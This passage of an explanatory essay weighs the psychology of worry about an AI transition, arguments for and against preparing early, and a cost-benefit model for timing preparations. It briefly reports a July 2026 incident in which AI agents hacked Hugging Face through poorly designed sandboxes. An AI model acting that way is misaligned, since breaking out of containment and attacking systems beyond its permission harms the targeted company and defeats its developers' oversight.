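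Fear may also change behavior more slowly than researchers assumed in these experiments. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road-safety research, describes a theory by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues that emotions mainly help people learn from what they have just done. A driver who overtakes on a bend and narrowly escapes a crash feels afraid, thinks over the decision, and learns not to overtake near dangerous bends. People have not had near misses with an AI transition that they could learn from in this way.

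### What worry does to attention

People need attentional control to ignore distractions or to move deliberately from one subject to another, and worry uses up their limited supply. *Approaching Cognitive Behavior Therapy For Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Hirsch, Beale and colleagues, 2019), a review of experiments, explains that people have less attentional control while they are actively worrying. This makes it harder to work and to stop worrying, because they need the same control to think about something else.

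Worrying in words seems to do more harm than worrying in images. People mostly worry in words and only occasionally in images. In one experiment that Hirsch and colleagues describe, people who worry a lot did worse than people who worry little on a test of attentional control while worrying in words, but not while worrying in images. In another, people who practised thinking about their worries in images had fewer intrusive negative thoughts afterwards than people who worried in words. Hirsch and colleagues think this is because verbal worry tends to be general and to move from one bad topic to the next before the worrier has settled anything. "AI will make us all useless" is a thought of this kind, and it gives the bookkeeper less to act on than a picture of her largest client cancelling in March with the rent due on the first of April.

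Worry also affects what people notice. People who worry a lot attend more to threatening words than to harmless ones, and Hirsch and colleagues report that this tendency is stronger just after a bout of worry. Anxious people also tend to interpret ambiguous events as threats, for example by taking a noise at night for a burglar. Experiments suggest that these habits help cause worry. When researchers trained volunteers with an anxiety disorder to reach harmless interpretations over ten sessions at home, the volunteers worried less a month later than a comparison group. Most news about AI is ambiguous, so a person who reads it just after worrying will probably find more in it to fear than she would at a calmer time.

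Georgiades and colleagues tested the hypothesis that people whose worry disrupts their lives pay attention to dangers whether or not they can do anything about them. They showed 92 students shapes on a screen that warned of a possible loud noise and the loss of 15 cents, which the students could prevent in some rounds but not in others. Contrary to the hypothesis, students with highly disruptive worry paid more attention to the warnings when they could prevent the harm. Students who worried a lot without disruption did not make this adjustment. The researchers advise caution because of limitations in their method, but the result gives some reason to doubt that people with disruptive worry fail to notice which dangers they can control. If they already notice, the therapists' advice to focus on what one can control may be hard to follow for some other reason.

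Critics of warnings about extinction fear that these warnings draw society's attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. Because the researchers assigned the headlines at random, this is good evidence about the short-term effect of reading them. It is weaker evidence about what happens when one subject dominates the news for years, or when a legislature has time for only one bill.

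The critics' concern resembles the older idea of a "finite pool of worry", which holds that people who worry more about one thing must worry less about others. The pandemic gave researchers a chance to test this. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) compared British people's answers from before the pandemic with those from its first months, and found little sign that they had become less concerned about climate change. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco and colleagues, 2023) found that people's attention shifted from climate change to the pandemic, but that they did not worry about climate change less. Somebody can therefore worry about both extinction and unemployment, but reading about extinction still takes time she could spend on her household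 accounts.

### What worry does to health

People with generalised anxiety disorder worry persistently and excessively about many subjects and cannot control the worry. According to Hirsch and colleagues, 6 to 7% of European and American adults have the disorder at some point in their lives, and without treatment it often lasts for decades. In European samples it costs about 5,300 euros per patient each year, including the cost of missed work. *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry* reports that many people fall just short of the diagnosis but are about as distressed and impaired as those who have it. The paper also links excessive worry to depression, insomnia, poorer thinking and difficulty with everyday tasks.

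Ordinary worry may also be bad for the body. McCaul and Goetz cite a study that followed men over time, in which those who worried more about social conditions, such as a recession, were more likely to develop coronary heart disease. Of these health findings, this one is the closest to worry about AI, since an individual can do little about a recession. But McCaul and Goetz stress that all the evidence linking normal worry to poor health is correlational. Men who worried about recessions may have been poorer or in less secure jobs, and either could have harmed their hearts.

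In *Exposing Worry's Deceit* (2020), LaFreniere and Newman measured how often worries come true. Twenty-nine people with generalised anxiety disorder recorded their worries for ten days as part of a treatment, and tracked the outcomes for thirty days. Independent raters judged the outcomes. Of the participants' predictions, 91.4% did not come true, and the most common result for an individual was that none did. Participants had greatly overestimated how likely their fears were. Those with a higher share of false predictions also improved more during treatment, which suggests but does not prove that seeing one's fears fail to come true helps.

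A month is too short to test a fear about an event with no known date. The participants worried about many things that could happen within a month, so the 91.4% figure does not give the chance that a fear about AI is wrong. Suppose the AI transition has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it arrives within a particular thirty days is about 0.4%, so someone who tracked this worry for a month would have a more than 99% chance of recording it as untrue. But the chance that it arrives within twenty years is about 64%.

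The count also gives every worry the same weight, whether it concerns an awkward phone call or the loss of a home. A householder who had forty years of false alarms about fire would still have been right to buy insurance. The study does show that people with this disorder overestimate danger by a wide margin, so the strength of their fear, including their fear about AI, is poor evidence of how likely the feared event is. Forecasts will give them a better estimate.

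Feared events rarely happen, so a worrier who feels relieved afterwards may come to believe that the worrying helped, as Fishback, Chriki and colleagues explain in *Heart Rate Variability Moderates the Association Between Beliefs About Worry* (2020). Some people with generalised anxiety disorder superstitiously believe that worrying about something makes it less likely. Others believe that worry motivates them, helps them solve problems or prepares them for the worst. Among the 109 students in the study, those who thought worry more useful tended to have more severe symptoms of the disorder (r = 0.56). The study cannot show whether the belief makes people worry or whether people who worry look for a justification.

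With AI, a person could go on making this mistake for decades. She would see each year without a transition as a reward for worrying and each alarming headline as proof that she was right. If she thinks she is staying prepared, she can check by listing the preparations she has made.

### From cancer to AI

The health studies concern dangers for which people already have a remedy. Vrinten and colleagues report that the bowel test can reduce deaths from bowel cancer by up to a quarter among people who complete at least one round. In England the health service posts the kit to people's homes. A worried person only has to use it and send it back, and the result may end the worry. The bookkeeper has no comparable remedy for the AI transition, and no test will show her that the danger has passed.

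Worry also prompts people to do what they believe will protect them, whether or not it does. McCaul and Goetz found that worried women were more likely to have tests, including an ultrasound scan that was only "supposedly useful" for detecting ovarian cancer. Doctors can eventually compare people who had a test with people who did not, and drop the tests that don't work, but people preparing for an AI transition cannot compare their preparations in this way before it comes. Someone frightened about her job may pay for an expensive course and feel much better, even though software will take over the skill it teaches within two years.

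The closest evidence for AI comes from a German experiment. In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (2023), Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner told a randomly chosen group of workers how far machines could automate their occupations. On average, workers had underestimated this, especially those in the most automatable jobs. The information made them more concerned about their professional future and more willing to take further training. In highly automatable occupations, willingness to train rose by about five percentage points.

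The researchers assigned the information at random, so it must have caused both changes. But they did not assign the concern. Workers may have wanted training because they were uneasy, or just because they had learned something about their jobs, as Rogers's theory would suggest. The experiment also measured only willingness to train, and the bowel examinations show how easily people say they will do something and then don't. Workers who enrol benefit only if the training leads to work that remains available long enough.

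The health findings therefore apply best to dangers that resemble an illness with a known treatment. Losing income is one of these, since savings help whatever the cause. Worry about losing income may well prompt a person to set up a monthly transfer to savings, and frightening messages are best at promoting one-time steps like this. Worry is less likely to sustain ten years of study or campaigning, though the evidence from cancer tests is almost no help in judging whether it would. An individual has no protective step against human extinction comparable to a screening test. Witte's theory predicts that frightened people in this position will mostly try to calm themselves, for example by avoiding the subject.

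### Telling useful worry from harmful worry

In *Functional and dysfunctional fear of COVID-19*, Solymosi, Jackson and colleagues (2021) tried to separate worry that helps people from worry that harms them. They adapted a method from research on fear of crime and surveyed people in ten British cities during the first lockdown, 1,100 in May 2020 and 1,019 in June. They counted a person's worry as functional if she took precautions that made her feel safer, and neither the worry nor the precautions much affected her quality of life. They counted it as dysfunctional if either one reduced her quality of life, if she took no precautions, or if her precautions did not make her feel safer. After weighting the answers to match the cities' populations, they classed 35% of people as unworried, 22% as functionally worried and 43% as dysfunctionally worried.

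Dysfunctional worriers reported more anxiety, anger, loneliness and unhappiness than unworried people. Functional worriers reported slightly less of these feelings than the unworried. This partly follows from the definitions, because anyone who said worry was spoiling their life went into the dysfunctional group. The comparison therefore doesn't show that moderate worry makes people happier.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. The researchers conclude that the groups did not differ in overall compliance with the lockdown. But in their analysis of social distancing in June, functional worriers reported about a third fewer breaches than comparable unworried people, while dysfunctional worriers did not clearly differ from the unworried. If that result is right, the people whose lives suffered most from worry got no clear extra protection from it. These data are also correlational. Functional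 worriers felt more in control of whether they caught the virus, and people who had suffered more from the pandemic, such as by losing a job or being unable to pay bills, were more likely to worry dysfunctionally, so their worse circumstances may explain some of what looks like a bad way of worrying.

The scheme has two weaknesses as a guide to worry about AI. It rates precautions by whether they make people feel safer, which even expensive and useless ones can do. It also treats a burdensome precaution as a sign of bad worry. Among the worried people in the survey, 18% said that their precautions reduced their quality of life but that the worry did not. The scheme counted them as dysfunctional, even though staying at home during an epidemic may be well worth it. Someone who gives up a holiday to save money would count as dysfunctional for the same reason.

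Therapists make a related distinction between practical and hypothetical worry. *Internet-Administered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Common Mental Health Difficulties*, which describes a treatment for parents of children treated for cancer, gives the example of a parent who worries about infection and keeps the child away from sources of it. That worry concerns a practical problem and can be very productive. A parent who worries without any particular reason that the cancer will return has no solution to find. Worry about AI often mixes the two, so it helps to look at one fear at a time. Readers can adapt the British scheme by asking themselves three questions about each fear:

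1. What have I done in the past month because of this worry, or what have I found out that I needed to know?
2. In what situation would that leave me or anyone else better off, even if it did not make me feel safer?
3. Apart from the cost of the precaution itself, have my sleep, my work and my time with other people stayed much as they were?

A worry is functional if the person can give a definite answer to the first two questions and say yes to the third. If she cannot name anything she has done or learned, and she is sleeping badly, the worry is harming her without helping her. Some people take a sensible precaution and still lose sleep. The bookkeeper, for example, may set up her monthly transfer and still dread AI every evening. She can keep the transfer and treat the dread as a separate problem, for instance by postponing worry to a fixed time of day.

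The answers can change quickly. Between the two British surveys, about three weeks apart, 29% of people changed groups. A worry that leads to something useful one month may only keep a person awake the next, so it makes sense to ask the questions again every few weeks while the worry lasts.

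## Whether not knowing the date is a reason to wait

Someone who has stopped dreading AI still has to decide when to prepare for it. Not knowing the date can seem like a good reason to wait, because money and effort spent now will be wasted if the transition never comes, comes in 2080, or takes a form nobody pictured. Several prominent people have argued for waiting, or something close to it, for different reasons. Some think it is too early to do anything useful or that nobody can foresee the results. Others expect clearer signs later or fear the damage false alarms do.

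### Mars and the turbojet

Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, said in an interview that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. If people settle Mars, he said, it may be crowded and polluted in a few centuries, but nobody can work on that productively today. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and added "I don't know". The website Robohub (2015) listed the interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, on 27 February 2015. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he made the same comparison at a conference on 9 March 2016, and the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) quoted it a year later.

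Ng was claiming that the danger is remote and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. Both claims are plainly true of crowding on Mars, where nobody lives. For AI, the first claim requires knowing that the date is far off, and Ng said "I don't know" only about whether it was hundreds or thousands of years away. Asked about the next forty years, Ng answered that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. That may be true, but it doesn't establish when they will be found. Two years later, researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. People still dispute whether it can lead to human-level AI, but a missing idea can evidently turn up quickly.

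In New Delhi in October 2026, Ng instead compared AI to aviation, in which engineers keep finding and fixing faults, and said that AI is in the middle of that process. NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) also quotes him as saying that important engineering work remains to "corral" AI systems. He therefore no longer thinks it is too early to work on controlling AI. He still dismisses extinction, but on the grounds that it is implausible. In September he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science", and in a December 2023 statement to a US Senate forum he put the chance of AI causing human extinction at roughly one in 10 million over a century (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

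Giving such a low figure requires great confidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. If Ng's risk is spread evenly over the century, Hubinger's estimate for a decade is at least ten million times Ng's. If Ng allowed even one chance in a thousand that a figure of 10% is right, that alone would raise his own estimate to one in 10,000, a thousand times what he told the Senate forum.

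Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a better version of the argument. In June 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. TechSpot quotes the remark from the BBC. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported on 15 June that he had called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". In an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he expanded on the comparison, saying that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, skipped the tests and put a thousand people in it. Engineers took decades to make airliners very safe, and he expects the same of AI.

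This argument does not depend on the date. An engineer cannot strengthen a turbine blade that nobody has designed, whether the first jet is five years away or fifty. But much of what keeps jet passengers alive does not depend on the engine's design. By 1930 governments already licensed pilots, inspected aircraft and investigated crashes, and all of this carried over to jets. The bookkeeper's savings would also help her whatever the design of the AI that takes her clients. LeCun told TIME that he had already thought for years about how to make such systems safe, although their design was unfinished. He said engineers could do it by building in objectives that the system cannot violate.

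TIME's editors added a note to the interview pointing out that the trial and error behind today's safe airliners killed thousands of passengers. Aviation could learn from those crashes because most people were not on board. AI developers can learn the same way only if everyone else survives the first serious failure. LeCun thinks they will. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he argued that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

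In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun also says that recent incidents do not worry him. In the best known, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the company Hugging Face. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers test AI. If he is right, better sandboxes could have prevented the July hack, but only if someone had built them beforehand, which is a reason to prepare early.

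In February 2026, Yann LeCun still said human-level AI was years away, and he called large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, a dead end on the way to it (Hindustan Times, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). But he has also started a company to find another way. It has raised $1.03 billion, and he says its approach may lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, 2026). If the company succeeds, it will have invented the route to human-level AI that nobody had in 2023, and he cannot know when that will happen.

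### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's starship

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes they would bring. In his view, people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology imperfectly, and the longer-term ones hardly at all. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely.

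He also explains why careful people might still talk themselves into expecting a catastrophe. It is easier to describe how something could be destroyed than how a changed society would hold together. The longer people reason about the future from scratch, the more ways to fail they think of, and the more pessimistic they become. He calls the result an "illusion of predictability".

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied there in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog). The fallacy is to reason from "we have no idea how this will go" to "therefore, it'll be fine". He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody could say what would happen next, but nobody would take that as a reason not to worry.

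Alexander then tries three ways of making Cowen's argument work:

- Inventions have hardly ever threatened humanity, so perhaps we should assume that this one won't either. But the answer depends on what one counts. About a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have killed nobody off, while by Alexander's count a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, and wiped it out each time.
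- Extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so perhaps it has a 1% chance. But this assumes that the outcomes are equally likely, and anyone could lower the chance further by thinking of more of them. The aliens might be missionaries, or want to buy uranium.
- Nobody has proved that AI will kill everyone, so perhaps the chance is zero. Alexander compares this with doctors who said early in the COVID-19 pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied it.

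These replies refute the claim that uncertainty makes extinction unlikely, but they are weaker against what Cowen says about bias. If long reasoning about an unfamiliar future does push people towards pessimism, then Alexander's own estimate, a 33% chance that AI causes extinction, is probably too high, and the starship example doesn't show otherwise. His suggestion for cases of total ignorance, which is to give an unknown statement a probability of 50%, doesn't help either. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will do neither" can't all have a 50% chance, because at most one of them can be true. His answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which is the same problem he finds in Cowen's argument.

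Cowen's point about bias is therefore a good reason to lower a high estimate, but he gives no way to tell by how much, and the point doesn't justify an estimate close to zero. The point also applies to hopeful stories. Cowen expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is a prediction about the long-term results of a radical technology. He can point to the printing press and fire, which turned out well on balance, but people can only look back on technologies that their ancestors survived, so they would find a good record even if the risks had been high.

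Cowen wants people to go ahead with AI rather than wait, because he thinks the calm of recent decades will end anyway, "probably pretty soon". He supports work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and has paid for some of it. Someone who accepted everything he says could still save money, train inspectors and fund safety research, but would avoid preparing for one detailed scenario as if it were sure to happen.

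Alexander points out that people used to make the same mistake about dates. They said nobody knew when advanced AI would arrive, then carried on as if it were decades away. He observes that when nobody has any idea, "sometimes the answer turns out to be 'soon'".

### Waiting for the date to become clear

In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord warns against two mistakes that he thinks are common among policymakers. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date suits them. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to his town has a 20% chance of erupting in the coming year. Because experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt, the mayor acts as if it won't. He is right that there may be no eruption, but he still has a duty to allow for one.

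The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to go away. Ord thinks it is very unlikely to do so before the transition arrives, when there will be time only for knee-jerk responses. A government that puts off its decision is therefore choosing one of the bluntest and least effective responses, though it may believe it is keeping its options open.

Real volcanoes are easier to predict than this, because they often shake and swell before they erupt. A mayor who trusts the instruments can reasonably put off evacuating the town until they detect these signs. But he can't put off building a second road out, because the instruments might give him only a few days' warning, which is too little time to build one.

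Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued in 2017 that no such warning would come. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* opens with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that people who see smoke already know there may be a fire, and that an alarm gives them social permission to act. Once it rings, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for walking out.

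He expected no event to do this for AI. Impressive results would keep appearing, and after each one respected people would say that the real thing was still far away. He thought that even those closest to the work might not know better. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew.

The warnings of 2025 and 2026 test both men's claims. Constantin reports that the post Jacob Coxon wrote on leaving Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached 150 million views. Four days later Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about people feeling foolish for being afraid, because nobody needed to feel that way once the people building the technology said they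 were afraid too.

An alarm is supposed to make everyone act, though, and these warnings did not. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dissented, and Donald Trump called fears about AI "a hoax", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Within days, technology workers were parodying Coxon's post by replacing extinction with something absurd. People also disagreed about what counted as evidence of danger. Ng and LeCun both knew about the attack on Hugging Face but regarded it as an ordinary engineering failure.

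Ord's claim has held up better so far. Coxon wrote of people who believe that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, while LeCun still says human-level AI is years away. The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues and by the expert panel are still more than twenty years apart, partly because their definitions differ. Many people came to believe from the warnings that the danger was real, but they did not learn when it would arrive. But Ord's claim is about the whole period up to the transition, so nobody can confirm it yet. People have also learned useful things by waiting. The attack on Hugging Face showed developers where their sandboxes leak, though it did not reveal a date for the transition.

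Amodei has made a respectable argument that governments should first require AI companies to be open about what they are doing, then use the evidence to write binding rules. Laws are hard to undo, and rules written too early can end up as "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* grants this but compares his plan with his own forecast that powerful AI was one or two years away. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and SB 53, a fairly light Californian transparency law, did not pass until September 2025. If a light law takes almost three years, legislators who wait for a sign that powerful AI is a year away won't have time to pass a strict one.

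Legislators can act without settling the argument. The European Union's AI Act lists the risks that Ng wants people to work on, such as cyberattacks, in the same paragraph as loss of control over AI, which he calls fiction. Constantin points out that Europe put both into law before the current dispute began, and that companies already have to comply.

### When the alarm is false

If an unknown date is a reason to warn people early, some warnings will come long before the event, and others will be about an event that never happens. The person who raises one of these false alarms loses credibility, and the people who believe it may make decisions they regret.

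Ord writes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He and Mowshowitz both expect some of this over *AI 2027*. A forecast by Amodei will be tested at about the same time. In early 2025 he said that AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. LeCun told an audience in June 2026 that there would be no such country "next year". If 2027 passes without one, many people will think LeCun has won the whole argument, although Amodei said only that it was possible by then.

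The loss of credibility would matter most if the transition came late. If it came in 2040, the warnings of 2026 could look silly by 2032, and the people who gave them might have lost their influence just as the danger was growing. AI will probably keep improving in the meantime, which should keep some people listening. But a public that has used AI happily for years may trust its own experience more than an old warning.

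Some critics think the alarms are dishonest. Ng says that companies stoke fear to get publicity, impress investors and persuade regulators to block free competitors. The investor Steve Eisman accuses them of trying to "manufacture a crisis". Constantin's outlet looked into the wave of posts that followed Coxon's resignation and found imitation rather than coordination. Companies clearly have these motives, and people should trust their warnings less because of them. But the same suspicion applies to much of the reassurance, since Huang sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold and LeCun runs a rival company.

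LeCun thinks the real danger is people making life-altering decisions because of exaggerated claims, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He says, without giving figures, that a small proportion of high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will take their jobs and then cause human extinction. He tells young people they still need to go to college. A student who skips a degree in 2026 because she expects the world to change completely by 2028 will be badly placed in 2035 if it hasn't.

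Even specialists make decisions based on how soon they think advanced AI will arrive. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about risks to humanity's survival, because he thought advanced AI might be too close for a book to matter. There was time after all, and he now meets people who work on these risks because they read it. He then believed for a while that it was too late to write another book, but he now thinks he overrated that argument too.

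Anyone who ties her plans to the latest forecast will have to keep changing them. Ord describes a graph on which the average forecast at Metaculus, a prediction website, fell from about fifty years until AGI to about five within a five-year period. Researchers surveyed thousands of AI scientists in 2022 and again in 2023, and the expected wait shrank by about 30% between the two surveys. But some forecasts have moved later. A few years ago Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace 99% of remote workers was 2027, and he then changed it to a somewhat later date. Ege Erdil, who is well known for forecasting late dates, moved his earlier over the same period. The forecasters FutureSearch follows have also moved in both directions.

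People who said "not soon" have had to revise their views as well. Ord cites an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner on how the meaning of "long timelines" has changed. Before ChatGPT, people with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within thirty years and called work on controlling it premature. Many people with long timelines today expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years, which used to count as a short timeline. Ng has changed his mind about a nearer danger, job losses. In 2015 he thought they were a bigger worry than evil AI, but he wrote in his newsletter, The Batch (May 2026), that "there will be no AI jobpocalypse".

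The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what people do in response. Suppose the bookkeeper had read in 2023 that the transition would probably come in 2027. If she had started saving $300 a month, she would have $14,400 by the end of 2027 and no reason to regret it, even if the transition had not come. If she had instead spent $300 a month that would have gone into her pension, she would be short $14,400 plus whatever the money would have earned. If she had closed her business, she would have lost four years' income.

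The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust drastic steps that only make sense if the transition comes by a certain year, and to word warnings carefully. A forecaster who gives a one in five chance of arrival within five years thinks the transition probably won't come in that time. She can say so at the start, though some listeners will still remember only the five years. Ord advises people who work on these risks to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if the transition came late.

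### What follows from an unknown date

If no one knows when an AI transition will happen, no one has grounds to be confident that it will come soon or that it won't. Someone who quits her job because she is sure the transition will come by 2028 is claiming to know the date. So is someone who makes no preparations because she is sure it is at least twenty years off, even if she would call herself merely sceptical. Not knowing the date doesn't make every year equally likely, however, or make the danger large.

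Waiting therefore needs a reason beyond not knowing the date. It makes sense when a preparation is quick enough to make after the signs appear, or when people will soon know much better what to prepare for. LeCun's argument about engines is a reason of the second kind to delay work that depends on a particular design. Neither reason applies to every preparation. The bookkeeper can wait to choose a ten-week course until she sees which of her tasks software is taking over, and she will probably choose better then. But saving six months' wages will take her five years if she can put aside a tenth of her pay, so she may need to start before the signs appear.

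## Calculating whether to prepare now or later

Whether a preparation is worth starting before any sign of the transition depends on what it costs, how much it would save, how long it takes to become useful, and how likely the transition is in any given year. A short calculation can combine these. The inputs are uncertain, but the calculation can still show which ones affect the answer most.

### A simple model

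Suppose a hospital can spend $100,000 on training its staff to work without computers. When the AI transition comes, attacks will shut the computers down for a while, and the training will save the hospital $300,000. Assume for now that the training is quick and that nobody forgets it.

Because the hospital pays today and benefits later, it has to discount the benefit. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $100 next year is worth about $97 today, since the hospital could earn interest on the $97 in the meantime. If the transition has a 4.5% chance of arriving each year, a dollar received when it arrives is worth 60 cents today. Roughly, 4.5% of the dollar is paid out each year and another 3% is lost to delay, so the share paid out is 4.5/7.5, or 60%. The $300,000 benefit is therefore worth $180,000 today, or $80,000 after subtracting the cost of the training.

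If the training takes five years, there is a 20% chance that the transition comes first and the hospital wastes its money. Discounting over five years also reduces the benefit by 14%. The expected benefit is then 69% of the $180,000, or $123,700, which leaves only $23,700 after the cost of the training.

In symbols, C is the cost, B is what the preparation saves when the transition comes, L is the lead time in years, h is the yearly arrival chance and r is the discount rate. The expected value of starting now is

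V = B × h/(h + r) × e^(−(h + r)L) − C

The chance that the transition comes in a short interval dt, t years from now, is h × e^(−ht) × dt, and a benefit at that time is worth e^(−rt) times its full amount today. Multiplying these by B and adding up the results for all times after L gives the first part of the formula. Strictly, h is a continuous rate, which is higher than the chance over a whole year. A rate of 4.5% gives a 4.4% chance for the coming year, and a rate of 50% gives a 39% chance.

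Suppose the hospital puts off the quick training for a year. If the transition comes during that year, the hospital gets nothing. If it doesn't, the hospital faces the same choice as today, because h has not changed and nobody has learned anything. Starting in a year is therefore worth $74,200, which is the original $80,000 reduced by the chance that the transition comes first and by a year's discounting. In general, a delay of T years multiplies V by e^(−(h + r)T). Any delay therefore reduces the gain when V is positive. It also reduces the loss when V is negative, but never preparing avoids that loss entirely. As long as h is constant and there is nothing to learn, the hospital should start now if V is positive and never prepare if V is negative.

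Waiting would make sense if the hospital knew the date. With h at 4.5%, the average wait is 22 years. If the transition were certain to come in exactly 22 years, the hospital could keep its $100,000 in the bank until just before then. The training would be worth about $103,000 today, compared with $55,000 if the hospital paid for it now. A hospital that doesn't know the date can't time its spending this way, which leaves it worse off but also removes one of the best reasons to wait.

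### Why a very near date favours quick preparations

A preparation breaks even (V = 0) when B/C equals (h + r)/h × e^((h + r)L). The table gives the break-even B/C at a discount rate of 3% for a preparation that works immediately and for one that takes five years.

| Yearly arrival chance (h) | Chance this gives | B/C needed if it works at once | B/C needed if it takes five years |
|---|---|---|---|
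| 1% | About one in ten within ten years | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 2% | About one in five within eleven years | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 4.5% | One in five within five years | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 17% | One in two within four years | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 50% | About two in five within one year | 1.1 | 15.0 |

Ord's estimate in his Forethought essay, a one in five chance within five years, implies an annual rate of 4.5%. Kokotajlo's older forecast, with a median four years away, implies 17%. The expert panel's estimates of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 both imply about 2%, so someone who assumes 1% is more sceptical than the panel. The newest forecast by Lifland and colleagues, a 35 to 65% chance before 2028, implies roughly 50%. These conversions are rough because the forecasters define the event differently.

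A quick preparation becomes easier to justify as h rises, because the benefit is likely to come sooner. For a slow preparation, a higher h also raises the chance that the transition comes before it is ready. If the preparation takes five years, that chance is 20% at Ord's rate, 57% at 17% and 92% at 50%. A five-year preparation is easiest to justify at an h of about 6%, where the two effects balance and it has to save 2.35 times its cost. It is about as hard to justify on Kokotajlo's older curve, where it would probably be ready too late, as on the panel's forecast, where the benefit is too far off.

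The disagreement about dates therefore matters much less for quick preparations. A quick preparation that lasts and saves at least four times its cost is worth making at every rate in the table. A preparation that takes five years and saves five times its cost is worth making at any rate from 1% to 17%, but not at 50%.

Someone who can't choose between the forecasts can average them, as Ord suggests. The average should be of what each dollar of B is worth today, not of the B/C figures. With equal weights on the four rates from 2% to 50%, a quick preparation has to save about 1.4 times its cost, and one that takes five years has to save about 3.6 times its cost.

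### What waiting can teach

So far we have assumed that the hospital would learn nothing by waiting, which is often false. Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea for decisions about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a planner can develop a piece of wild land now or next year. She cannot undo the development, and she will not know how valuable the land is until next year. If she develops it now, it will be too late to choose when she finds out.

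*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains that cost-benefit analysts had long replaced uncertain future benefits with their average. This leaves out the advantage of choosing after the uncertainty has gone. A planner who waits can make the best choice in each case, so she should expect the average of the best outcomes. If she decides in advance, she has to make the same choice for every case, and the most she can expect is the average outcome of the choice that is best on average. The option value is the first average minus the second, and it can never be negative.

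The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later analysed a firm deciding whether to build a factory before it knows if the price of its product will rise or fall. The firm can wait a year and build only if the price has risen. Fisher showed that their option value has the same form as the one for wild land. He also stressed that the right to postpone is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. Postponing gains nothing in the model above because the decision-maker learns nothing by waiting.

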